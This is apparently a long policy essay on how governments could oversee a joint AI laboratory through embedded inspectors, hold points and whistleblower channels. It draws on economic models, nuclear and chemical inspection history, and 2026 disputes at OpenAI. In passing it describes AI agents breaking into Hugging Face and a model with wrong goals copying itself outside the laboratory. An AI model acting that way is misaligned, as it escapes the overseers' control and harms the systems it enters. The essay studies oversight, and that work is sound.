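In September 2026 the proposal to put outsiders inside AI companies gained the companies' own support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to control the pace of frontier development and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. Charnock and colleagues report that he said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them, because they are key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says the evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, but the commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the terms OpenAI agreed in November fall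 short of it.

Amodei proposes a patrol that the company invites in. It can be thorough while the company is willing, but a company that dislikes the findings can narrow access next time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the pledges but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

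Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants private organisations to evaluate AI companies, with the US government backing their access. A few evaluators would be in a company at all times, reading its internal messages and logs, talking to its executives, and able to contact officials directly. They would watch the company rather than any particular model, because many of the most serious risks come from decisions such as how to set up a training run. He prefers private evaluators to officials mainly because he thinks the government lacks the expertise. He also expects several departments to fight over AI policy. A team inside a losing department would lose its influence, whereas private evaluators could work for whichever department wins.

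He adds that evaluators already know the people in the companies and understand how they talk. He suspects that people would go quiet in an internal discussion channel if security officials joined it. He also thinks placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, so he wants a layer of separation between the government and the companies.

Leicht and Wills disagree about how much power the people on the inside should have. Leicht's evaluators mostly supply information, and the government decides separately whether to act on it. Wills wants supervisors with discretion of their own. Leicht's arrangement depends on someone in the White House who can telephone a company and expect it to comply. A council of many governments has no such person unless the founding treaty creates one, so a joint laboratory needs Wills's approach more, at least for short delays.

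### Cost, secrets and unaccountable inspectors

Inspection would take a small part of the laboratory's budget. If each of the 20 inspectors cost €500,000 a year, including support staff and equipment, the total would be €10 million. The Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory would cost at least €10 billion a year, so inspection would take about 0.1 per cent of its budget. With five times as many inspectors, it would take about 0.5 per cent.

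Delay could cost far more than inspectors' salaries. Apollo Research points out that assessments of a training run can take place during the run, whereas tests of a finished model delay its release. This works for reading logs and questioning copies of the model, but an inspector who orders the run to stop would still cause delay, and the council would have to accept some wasted time if it wanted inspectors to have that power. The laboratory's staff would also spend hours answering questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison to coordinate the work, and expect the value of finding problems to far exceed the cost.

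Leaks are a more serious worry. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. OpenAI kept its visitors under escort and on company devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access, since the company does not have to send passwords or sensitive data over the internet. But people on site overhear things unrelated to their task.

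How well these precautions work depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as an improvement to a training method. The laboratory can keep the first kind on its own machines and limit how much of it leaves them. An inspector could remember the second kind, so the laboratory would have to rely on confidentiality agreements, and perhaps on a waiting period before inspectors could join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they have supervised.

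Leicht himself says that governments lack the staff, which is partly true, but private evaluators are also scarce. He thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, far fewer people than the Federal Reserve assigns to one large bank. Supporters of supervision reply that inspectors learn by inspecting, so a government that waits until it has enough experts will never have them. Apollo Research sees the same problem for private evaluators and would start with older training runs or small subsets of data, where a leak would do less harm.

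More staff would not entirely solve the problem. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Wills takes the objection about discretion without accountability most seriously, since he builds it into his test for when to supervise at all. An inspector with wide powers could become too lenient after years of sharing an office with the staff, or could hold up harmless work because she disliked a research lead. The council could limit the damage by requiring written reasons for any delay and letting the delay lapse unless the council renewed it. Charnock and colleagues would let the company check a report for factual errors and publish a reply, but not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. These rules would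 restrain an overzealous inspector but do little about a lenient one, because a decision not to investigate leaves hardly anything to review.

Staff can also hide things from inspectors. Financial firms must keep business conversations on company systems so that supervisors can read them, but two bankers can still talk in a corridor. Supporters of continuous inspection answer that evasion is a worse problem for any regulator with less access. This is persuasive when the alternative is an annual report, but less so when it is fire-alarm oversight, because an engineer who was present for a private conversation may know something that no inspector could find in the files.

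### When the governments own the laboratory

Many of these arguments apply to a joint laboratory with little change. Its work would be as complex and fast as a private company's, and a test of the finished model would miss the same things. Access would be easier in one respect, because the founders could write the inspectors' rights into the treaty before hiring anyone, whereas a private company can refuse to admit evaluators unless the law compels it. Leicht's worry about officials inside private firms would mostly disappear, because the governments would be inspecting their own property. The worry would return under Forethought's plan, in which private companies do the development under contract. That contract would then need to give the inspectors the same rights inside the company.

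His point about rival departments matters more when the rivals are countries. If the inspectors all came from the largest member, the others might not trust their reports. If each member sent its own, any inspector might pass the laboratory's secrets to companies at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faces a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to its individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A joint laboratory could adopt the same rule, but a member that wanted a run to go ahead might use its consent to keep out a demanding inspector. Private evaluators would still face some suspicion, since they have nationalities too and some already work for the laboratory's competitors.

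Apollo Research also expects outside evaluators to become better at finding scheming because they can spread their research over several developers. Inspectors who worked only for the joint laboratory would lack that advantage. The council could let them spend part of their time at private companies, if the companies agreed, although this would create another way for secrets to leak.

The largest difference is that the council would both own the laboratory and oversee it. The Federal Reserve does not own the banks it supervises, and gains nothing directly when one of them takes a profitable risk. The member governments would have paid for the training run that their inspector wanted to delay, and they would control her budget and next appointment. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that continues even when evaluators reach unwelcome conclusions. The treaty could do something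 similar by fixing the inspectors' budget and terms of office for several years. It could also require inspectors to send their reports to every member at the same time, so that neither the laboratory's director nor the largest shareholder could decide which governments heard about the missing tests.

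## The case for combining them, and whether many governments would act

Patrols and alarms fail for different reasons. Inspectors may never hear about a private conversation, and staff have little reason to report a mistake that suits them. A council could therefore run a light patrol over all of the laboratory's work and use reports from staff and outsiders to decide where inspectors should look harder. It could also set hold points, stages at which work must stop until the overseer consents. Builders follow a similar rule when they must let an inspector see the steel before they pour concrete over it.

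Hold points belong before steps whose harmful effects nobody can undo. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case. Internal deployment may be another, because a model with the wrong goals could then send copies of itself outside the laboratory. A hold point before a training run is harder to justify on these grounds, because the run can be stopped after it starts. But it would have forced the research leads in the story to show somebody their plan.

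In the earlier example, the inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of reading the change that removed the test stops, and there was a 49 per cent chance that an engineer would report it. If the two chances are independent, the council would learn of the change about 54 per cent of the time. That is only slightly better than relying on the engineers alone, so the combined approach depends heavily on the hold points, or on inspectors choosing files better than at random.

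Leicht proposes a similar combination for American AI companies. Besides permanent evaluators, he wants the government to be able to send investigators into a company after an incident to report on what happened and what should change. He complains that evaluators whom companies invite in after an incident get six days. He thinks officials who cannot investigate will use blunter tools, such as export controls on models or a visit from the National Security Agency. A council that received the engineer's warning would have the same problem if it could only ignore her or halt the whole laboratory.

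Alarms could also protect against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it oversees. Leicht worries that evaluators who know a company's staff well will be reluctant to confront them. He suggests rotating evaluators and supporting more evaluation organisations, but still calls this an open problem. An engineer who could write to the council without going through the inspectors could also report an inspector who had become too friendly with the research leads.

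### How much to patrol and how much to investigate

Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, compare monitoring with investigation. A regulator that investigates reports can pursue serious offences more often than minor ones, whereas a patrol does not know in advance where the serious offences are. Mookherjee and Png conclude that a regulator should deter small offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, it should set the maximum fine and vary how often it investigates according to severity. It has to monitor if people do not adequately report some offences or if investigations are too expensive.

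Suppose, for illustration, that the council's heaviest penalty would harm the laboratory's research leads by 100 units, and that dropping both test stops would gain them 50. They will obey only if they expect to be caught at least half the time. The patrol catches 10 per cent of such changes, so investigations must catch at least 44 per cent of those it misses. If engineers report 49 per cent of the missed changes, the council must investigate about nine reports in ten. If they report fewer than 44 per cent, investigating every report will not be enough, and the council will have to patrol more. The council need not investigate late paperwork that gains the leads only 2, because a penalty of slightly more than 20 each time the patrol finds it is enough to deter them.

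At an AI laboratory, it is hard to know which offences are serious. Skipping a test stop could be harmless or disastrous depending on what the model can do, which the test was meant to measure. Penalties may also do little to deter research leads who believe the run is safe. The council would still want the light patrol and the targeted investigations, but mainly to stop a dangerous run in time rather than to punish anyone for it.

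### Rules before harm and penalties after it

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), the economist Steven Shavell analysed when safety rules work better than making people pay for the damage they cause. In his model, each party can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. The parties differ in how much harm an accident would do. Each party knows how much harm its own accident would do, but the regulator knows only how those amounts are distributed across the parties.

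If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm, society wants each party to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a party that faces only lawsuits will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that somebody sues and *y* is everything the party owns. It takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay for all the harm. A regulator can avoid this by requiring a level of care in advance, but it has to set one standard for everybody, which will be too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

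In Shavell's numerical example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator relies on a rule alone, it should require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If each party owns $80,000 and faces a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit, the best policy combines the rule with the threat of lawsuits and lowers the required spending to $70, because most parties will spend more than that for fear of being sued. If each owns $60,000 and the chance is 50 per cent, the best requirement is again $86.12 and lawsuits add nothing.

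A joint laboratory would probably be an extreme version of the last case. Suppose an accident would do €1 trillion of damage, the laboratory could pay €10 billion, and it had an even chance of having to pay. It would take care as if the accident did €5 billion of damage, half of one per cent of the true figure. Immunity from national courts would weaken its incentive further. Victims might also not know whom to blame. A hospital whose computers failed after an attack by an AI system might never learn that somebody had deleted a test from a training plan. The *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008) explains that private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them, and that society may otherwise need public investigation.

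This argument strongly supports hold points but counts less against alarms, because Shavell compares rules with payments after an accident, whereas an engineer can sound an alarm before any harm occurs. The ignorance he attributes to regulators would also be a problem at the laboratory, since a hold point that applies to every run will delay many harmless ones. Inspectors who know the work could reduce these delays by clearing routine runs quickly.

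*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) adds administrative costs to the comparison. Lawsuits have an advantage here because they cost money only after somebody is harmed, while a regulator has to check compliance all the time. This is a reason for the laboratory to have few hold points.

### Nuclear inspections and what exposed the secret programmes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines routine patrols with more intrusive special inspections, which it can request if it judges that a state has given it inadequate information. On the routine patrols, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

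Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, counted only two attempts at a special inspection in the IAEA's history. He had run the agency's safeguards department, which carries out the inspections. The first attempt was in Romania in 1992, at the government's own request. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (1992), the new authorities had discovered laboratory research on nuclear fuel done under the former regime. The inspection went ahead without trouble.

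The other case was North Korea, which submitted its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. According to the IAEA, inspectors found that the declared plutonium and nuclear waste did not match the agency's own analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. In a later statement, the director general stressed that he had at first relied on an earlier invitation from a North Korean minister rather than request a special inspection. North Korea refused access, and in 1993 he requested a special inspection.

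North Korea refused that too and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. According to a United Nations history, the United States persuaded it to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. North Korea then accepted normal inspections at seven declared sites but continued to obstruct them. It tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. So by 2010, a special inspection had succeeded only where the government wanted it.

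The agency's board had decided in the early 1990s that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", and Heinonen says some people came to think they would never be needed. He thinks the agency should use them whenever it reaches an impasse, as he believed it had in Syria. After an air strike destroyed a building there in 2007, inspectors found uranium particles, and satellite images suggested that the building had been a reactor. Few special inspections need not mean weak oversight, because the agency can get access in other ways. South Korea and Libya had also failed to report some of their nuclear work, but they gave the agency all the access it wanted when it asked. Since 1997 many states have also accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice.

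Routine inspection helped to expose only one of the three best-known secret nuclear programmes, North Korea's. Part of Iraq's programme was next to sites that the International Atomic Energy Agency was already inspecting. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reports that the agency still concluded every year that Iraq's nuclear activities were peaceful. At the time, its inspectors mainly checked the material that states declared. Iraq's programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and intelligence agencies and a defector helped them. In Iran, an exiled opposition group publicly disclosed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors visited the following year.

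These cases support combining the two kinds of oversight fairly well. Routine inspectors found a discrepancy in the records of a declared programme, while outsiders were better at revealing places inspectors did not know about. In Iran, the disclosure would have been much less useful without inspectors who could check it. Still, there are only three cases, and any programme that escaped both kinds of oversight would not be among them.

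Even if the founding treaty guaranteed inspectors access to a joint laboratory, the member hosting it could use its police to keep them out. The host might also be the largest member, and it might want a training run to continue.

Finding a problem also does not mean that governments will agree on what to do. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors left Iran at the end of June 2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked its nuclear sites. In September 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a draft resolution that called on Iran to remedy its "non-compliance" and asked the agency's head to report the matter to the Security Council. The agency's board made the referral, according to Fakti's *IAEA*, but Russia and China opposed even holding a Council meeting, which the Council approved with 11 members in favour. By then the agency had been unable for more than a year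 to account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to the level that weapons need. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. A joint laboratory's members would almost certainly not be at war with it, but they could disagree just as openly about whether a problem justified action.

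### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members more power, on paper, than the IAEA's rules do. Under the convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors routinely visit declared chemical sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. That member has no right to refuse, though it can protect secrets unrelated to the accusation, for example by covering equipment.

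The convention also has safeguards against abuse. The organisation's executive council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. If it later decides that the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. This is more likely because accusing another country is risky than because the threat of inspection kept members honest. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the organisation that implements the convention later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after that. A government that accuses another may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because somebody has moved the evidence, the accused country can claim that they have cleared it. It may also demand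 an inspection in return.

Governments have had less confrontational options. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Britain invited the organisation's experts to test the poison on British soil instead of demanding an inspection in Russia. That choice may have been sensible for Britain, but a country that exposes a chemical weapons programme makes every other member safer while suffering most of the diplomatic harm itself.

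### Why several governments may inspect too little

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models this problem with two legislative committees that oversee one agency. Both value the agency's project, but only the agency knows how cheaply it could do the work. Each committee can pay for an audit that may reveal this cost, and both see the result, so each has a reason to let the other pay. Gailmard shows that they may audit too little even if they agree completely about what the agency should do.

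The same logic applies to a joint laboratory with five equal members. Suppose a year of inspections costs €10 million, and finding problems this way is worth €4 million to each member, whoever pays. The member that pays also gains €1 million from the expertise and publicity. Together, the five would spend €10 million to gain €21 million, so they should inspect. But a member paying alone would spend €10 million to gain €5 million, so if each decides separately, none will pay.

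Sometimes the members will make the right decision anyway. If inspections cost only €3 million, one member would benefit from paying for them alone. If they cost €25 million, they are not worth it even for all five members together, so the members are right to do without them. The members inspect too little when the cost is between €5 million and €21 million. With two members, that range would be only €5 million to €9 million. Gailmard thinks this can reconcile critics who say Congress neglects oversight with McCubbins and Schwartz, who deny it, since either side could be right depending on the cost.

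Forethought's plan makes the members very unequal, which could help. If the United States received 52 per cent of the shared benefit of €20 million, plus the €1 million that goes to whoever pays, it would gain €11.4 million and would pay for the inspections itself. The other members would get the inspections free, but they might not trust American inspectors. The benefits of avoiding a disaster might also be unrelated to equity shares.

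Better inspectors can leave the members worse off. Suppose each of two members gains €10 million if inspectors expose a problem, and a team of inspectors costs €2.3 million. If each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding the problem, two teams have an 84 per cent chance. The second team adds 24 percentage points, worth €2.4 million to the member that sends it, so both members send one. Now suppose that training raises each team's chance to 70 per cent. A second team would add only 21 points, worth €2.1 million to its sender, so only one member sends a team. The overall chance of finding the problem falls from 84 to 70 per cent, and even after saving the cost of one team, the two members together are €0.5 million worse off.

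Gailmard's model may overstate how tempted members are to leave inspections to others, because it assumes that every member sees every result. A government that inspected an AI laboratory might share what it learned only with its own companies. It would then have more reason to inspect, and the other members would benefit less from its inspections.

He also argues that the problem affects alarms as well as patrols if using them burdens the overseers. The council could receive the engineer's letter with little effort, but investigating it would take more, and the member that called for an investigation would have to take responsibility for the delay.

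### Shared inspectors, single-member triggers and automatic pauses

Governments that work together for years might overcome some of this by taking turns, because a member that never took its turn could lose the others' cooperation. Gailmard mentions repeated dealings as a standard remedy, along with a legislative leader who makes members do their share. A council of sovereign governments would have no such leader. He also suggests that members could trade concessions for oversight duties, although bargaining also takes time and effort.

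A more direct remedy is a permanent inspectorate with pooled funding. In the five-member example, each member would pay €2 million and gain €4 million. Gailmard suggests that the 1946 reorganisation of the US Congress, which greatly expanded the committees' staff, may have been an attempt to solve the same problem. But members can fall behind on their payments or cut the budget when they dislike a report. Even contributions fixed by treaty would pay only for finding problems, and members would still have to agree on how to respond. The IAEA is an inspectorate of this kind, and its members still could not agree about Iran.

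Letting any one member trigger an inspection would help with this, because a government that believed the engineer would not have to persuade the others first. The main risk is that a member would use this power to delay the laboratory, perhaps because its own companies were trying to catch up or because it wanted a concession on something else. If each of the five members could stop work for ten days twice a year, together they could stop it for 100 days a year. The council could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and let a three-quarters majority quickly cancel a request, but with five equal votes that would take four members, so any two could protect each other's requests. It would probably be better for work to continue during an inspection, with the inspectors deciding whether a short pause was necessary.

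The record of challenge inspections suggests the opposite danger, that members would be too polite to trigger an inspection. The inspectorate could keep the requesting member's name secret, but this would make dishonest requests less awkward as well as honest ones.

Automatic pauses do not depend on any government volunteering to act. The run would stop at each hold point, or whenever the laboratory failed to send the inspectors a required test result. It would resume only with the council's consent, so it would stay stopped if the governments did nothing. In the story, the missing results would have stopped the run even though none of the delegates understood the configuration files.

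A fixed rule stops safe runs as well as dangerous ones. The laboratory could also avoid a rule based on size by splitting a large run into smaller ones, and after many uneventful pauses the council might start to approve everything by habit. Under Forethought's voting rules, if resuming a run required a simple majority, the United States could restart it alone. If it required two-thirds, members with slightly more than a third of the votes could block it indefinitely. The treaty could prevent that with a time limit, but then the research leads could resume without approval by waiting for the pause to expire.

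## Warnings from the laboratory's own staff

If the research leads split a large run into smaller ones to avoid a hold point, the engineers who set up the smaller runs would know. An alarm about this would almost have to start with someone on the staff. That person would need to notice the problem, understand that it matters, and be willing to report it outside her own management.

### What staff see, and when

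The training engineers who edit the configuration files would notice that the two test stops were missing. But an engineer whose job is to keep thousands of chips running may not know why the stops were there or what the last tests found.

Safety researchers are better placed to judge what a missing test means, and they can spot dangers in a design before anyone trains the model. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, some staff at AI companies were discussing in the summer of 2026 designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. OpenAI's researchers had relied on such written steps to work out how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He could make that case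 inside the company while the designs were still under discussion.

Security staff watch who opens which files and what the models do on the network. They would probably be the first to notice a model copying itself during internal deployment. They also investigate leaks, so other staff may be reluctant to confide in them.

A secretive laboratory would probably give people access only to what their own work requires, which would scatter the evidence among them. The engineer would know about the deletion, a safety researcher would know that earlier results had been borderline, and a planner would know that the leads were behind schedule. Each of them might find nothing alarming in what they knew.

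### Why they might say nothing

Staff who speak up can lose a great deal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice that Daniel Kokotajlo faced when he left OpenAI in 2024. He could keep nearly $2 million in vested equity only if he signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Staff at a joint laboratory might own no shares, but few other employers could offer them the same work, and foreign staff who lost their jobs might also lose the right to live in the host country.

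Anonymity would protect staff less than it seems. If only four people knew about the deletion and one of them reported it in an anonymous letter, the leads would have only four suspects.

Staff must also keep secrets. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". At a joint laboratory, national secrecy laws could make it a crime to disclose confidential information. An engineer from one member country might not know whether she could legally describe a training run to another member's delegate.

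Others would keep quiet out of loyalty, or because they thought they could do more good by staying. A researcher who believes the laboratory is more careful than its private rivals may worry that after a scandal the work would shift to those rivals.

When the complaint is about a skipped test, the most common reason for staying silent may be doubt about the evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the missing tests would have found something dangerous. If the danger is great enough, the council would want to know about even that small a chance, but she would expect to look foolish 49 times out of 50. She might also be unable to point to a broken law. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations.

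Many of these pressures affect a whole team at once, so the chance that at least one of three engineers would tell the council is lower than the 49 per cent estimated earlier. Suppose half of all managers frighten their teams into silence, while under the other half each engineer has a two in five chance of reporting. Each engineer's average chance is still one in five, but the chance of at least one report falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 39 per cent.

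### A laboratory beyond national courts

Legal protection can make reporting less risky, but the usual laws might not apply to a joint laboratory. An international organisation's immunity from lawsuits keeps the host country from controlling it through the country's courts, but can also stop an employee from suing the organisation for firing her.

The leading European case is *Waite and Kennedy v Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1999. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, but a private company employed them and hired them out to the agency. When the work ended, they asked the German labour courts to recognise them as the agency's employees, but the courts accepted the agency's claim of immunity. The European Court rejected the men's argument that this violated their right to a court, mainly because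 the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, including the agency's appeals board and claims against the companies that had hired them out.

The case was about employment status rather than whistleblowing, but it shows roughly what a dismissed engineer could expect. A national court in Europe might refuse to hear her if the laboratory had a reasonable appeals system of its own. Staff of many international organisations, including CERN, can take employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization after going through internal appeals. Such a tribunal can decide whether the laboratory treated her lawfully, but it has no authority over the training run she complained about.

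In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the main American statute on the immunity of international organisations gives them only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover many commercial activities. A founding treaty can grant broader immunity, but the founders of a joint laboratory could instead waive its immunity in retaliation cases.

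The United Nations' record suggests that internal systems for reporting misconduct need a good deal of outside pressure. The Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (2018) warns that weak systems deter staff from reporting misconduct. The unit, which inspects UN bodies, examined 28 organisations. According to the news service TWN, these included the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the inspectors used a survey of staff across the system and interviews with more than 400 people. Only 17 of the interviewees had reported both misconduct and retaliation. Devex's *UN's lack of protection for whistleblowers* reports that the unit concluded that protection policies had "inconsistencies and limitations in operational effectiveness", and that staff who witnessed misconduct were unlikely to report it.

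The inspectors addressed nine recommendations to the heads of the organisations but could not compel them to adopt any. The UN's executives sent comments in December 2018, and the Joint Inspection Unit (2019) replied the following month. Staff may want to report the head of their own organisation, so a joint laboratory would need a channel that reached the council without passing through the director.

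Member governments can press for stronger whistleblower protections by withholding money. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017) describes an American law that withholds 15 per cent of US contributions from an international organisation unless the Secretary of State reports that it has adopted best practices on whistleblowing. By 2017 the United States had withheld money under this law only once. A large member of a joint laboratory would probably be even more reluctant, because withholding money would delay a model it wanted.

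Whether staff can sue their employer in national courts depends largely on who employs them. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, they would work for the laboratory itself, and immunities like CERN's would limit their access to those courts. Under Forethought's plan, most would work for private contractors, which they could usually sue there.

### What protects the staff of AI companies

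Those contractors' staff would have some new legal protection. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

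California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out the engineer who edits configuration files. The danger she reports must also be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A skipped test could expose people to harm on that scale, but she might struggle to show this without the test's results. She would not have to show catastrophic danger if the developer had broken SB 53, for example by violating the company's published safety framework.

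The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of EU law in a range of fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. An employee may go directly to a public authority, and in some circumstances to the press, for instance if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. If she shows that she made a report and was then dismissed, her employer must prove that it had other good grounds. The directive covers only breaches of the law, so it offers little protection to someone who reports a reckless but lawful training run.

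The main U.S. federal proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let somebody steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that their report was true. Under the bill, an engineer could plausibly report the missing test stops even if the leads had broken no law.

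Someone punished for such a report could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if no final decision came within 180 days, ask a federal court for a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation for her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law that protects aviation workers. She would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

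Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still arguing over the contents of the defence bill at the start of December. If neither route succeeds before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce the bill.

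Congress could also override California's law. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, would move safety rules for the most powerful AI systems from the states to the federal government (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues cite a report that one of the bill's authors is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict.

None of this fits a joint laboratory very well. The Senate bill protects reports to American regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, and to people inside the employer who can act on them, but not reports to an international council. An American engineer employed by a contractor might therefore be safer writing to her senator than to the council that oversees the laboratory. The founding treaty could fix this by requiring every member to pass a national law protecting reports to the council and its inspectors.

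### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang, a programme manager, had signed a letter that summer calling for slower AI development.

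The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September a technology news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR read the logs. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the news site's source.

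The fired researchers think OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Korbak, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni recalls being told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email through an account permission she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. In a letter published on 8 October, the researchers warned that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

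OpenAI rejects this account. The company said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

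The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail, although it may have legal reasons. In OpenAI's favour, the three had criticised AI development openly while they worked there. Zvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But the company had also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he maintains he shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

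The dismissals could silence other staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because colleagues who do not know the reasons have to guess. The evidence that this has happened comes from the three themselves, who say they are hearing it from people still at the company. If it has, the effect could be large. In the example with three independent engineers, halving each one's chance of reporting from 20 to 10 per cent would cut the chance of at least one report from 49 to 27 per cent. Embedded evaluators would also learn less, since they depend on staff talking to them frankly.

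Better legal protection might not have helped much. The Senate bill would cover Balesni's warnings to his superiors if they concerned a substantial and specific danger, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among those staff may report to. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A joint laboratory would need such rules from its first day, along with a channel to the inspectors that ran on the inspectors' own equipment. Staff would then not need disappearing messages, because the laboratory's managers could not read what they wrote.

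### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

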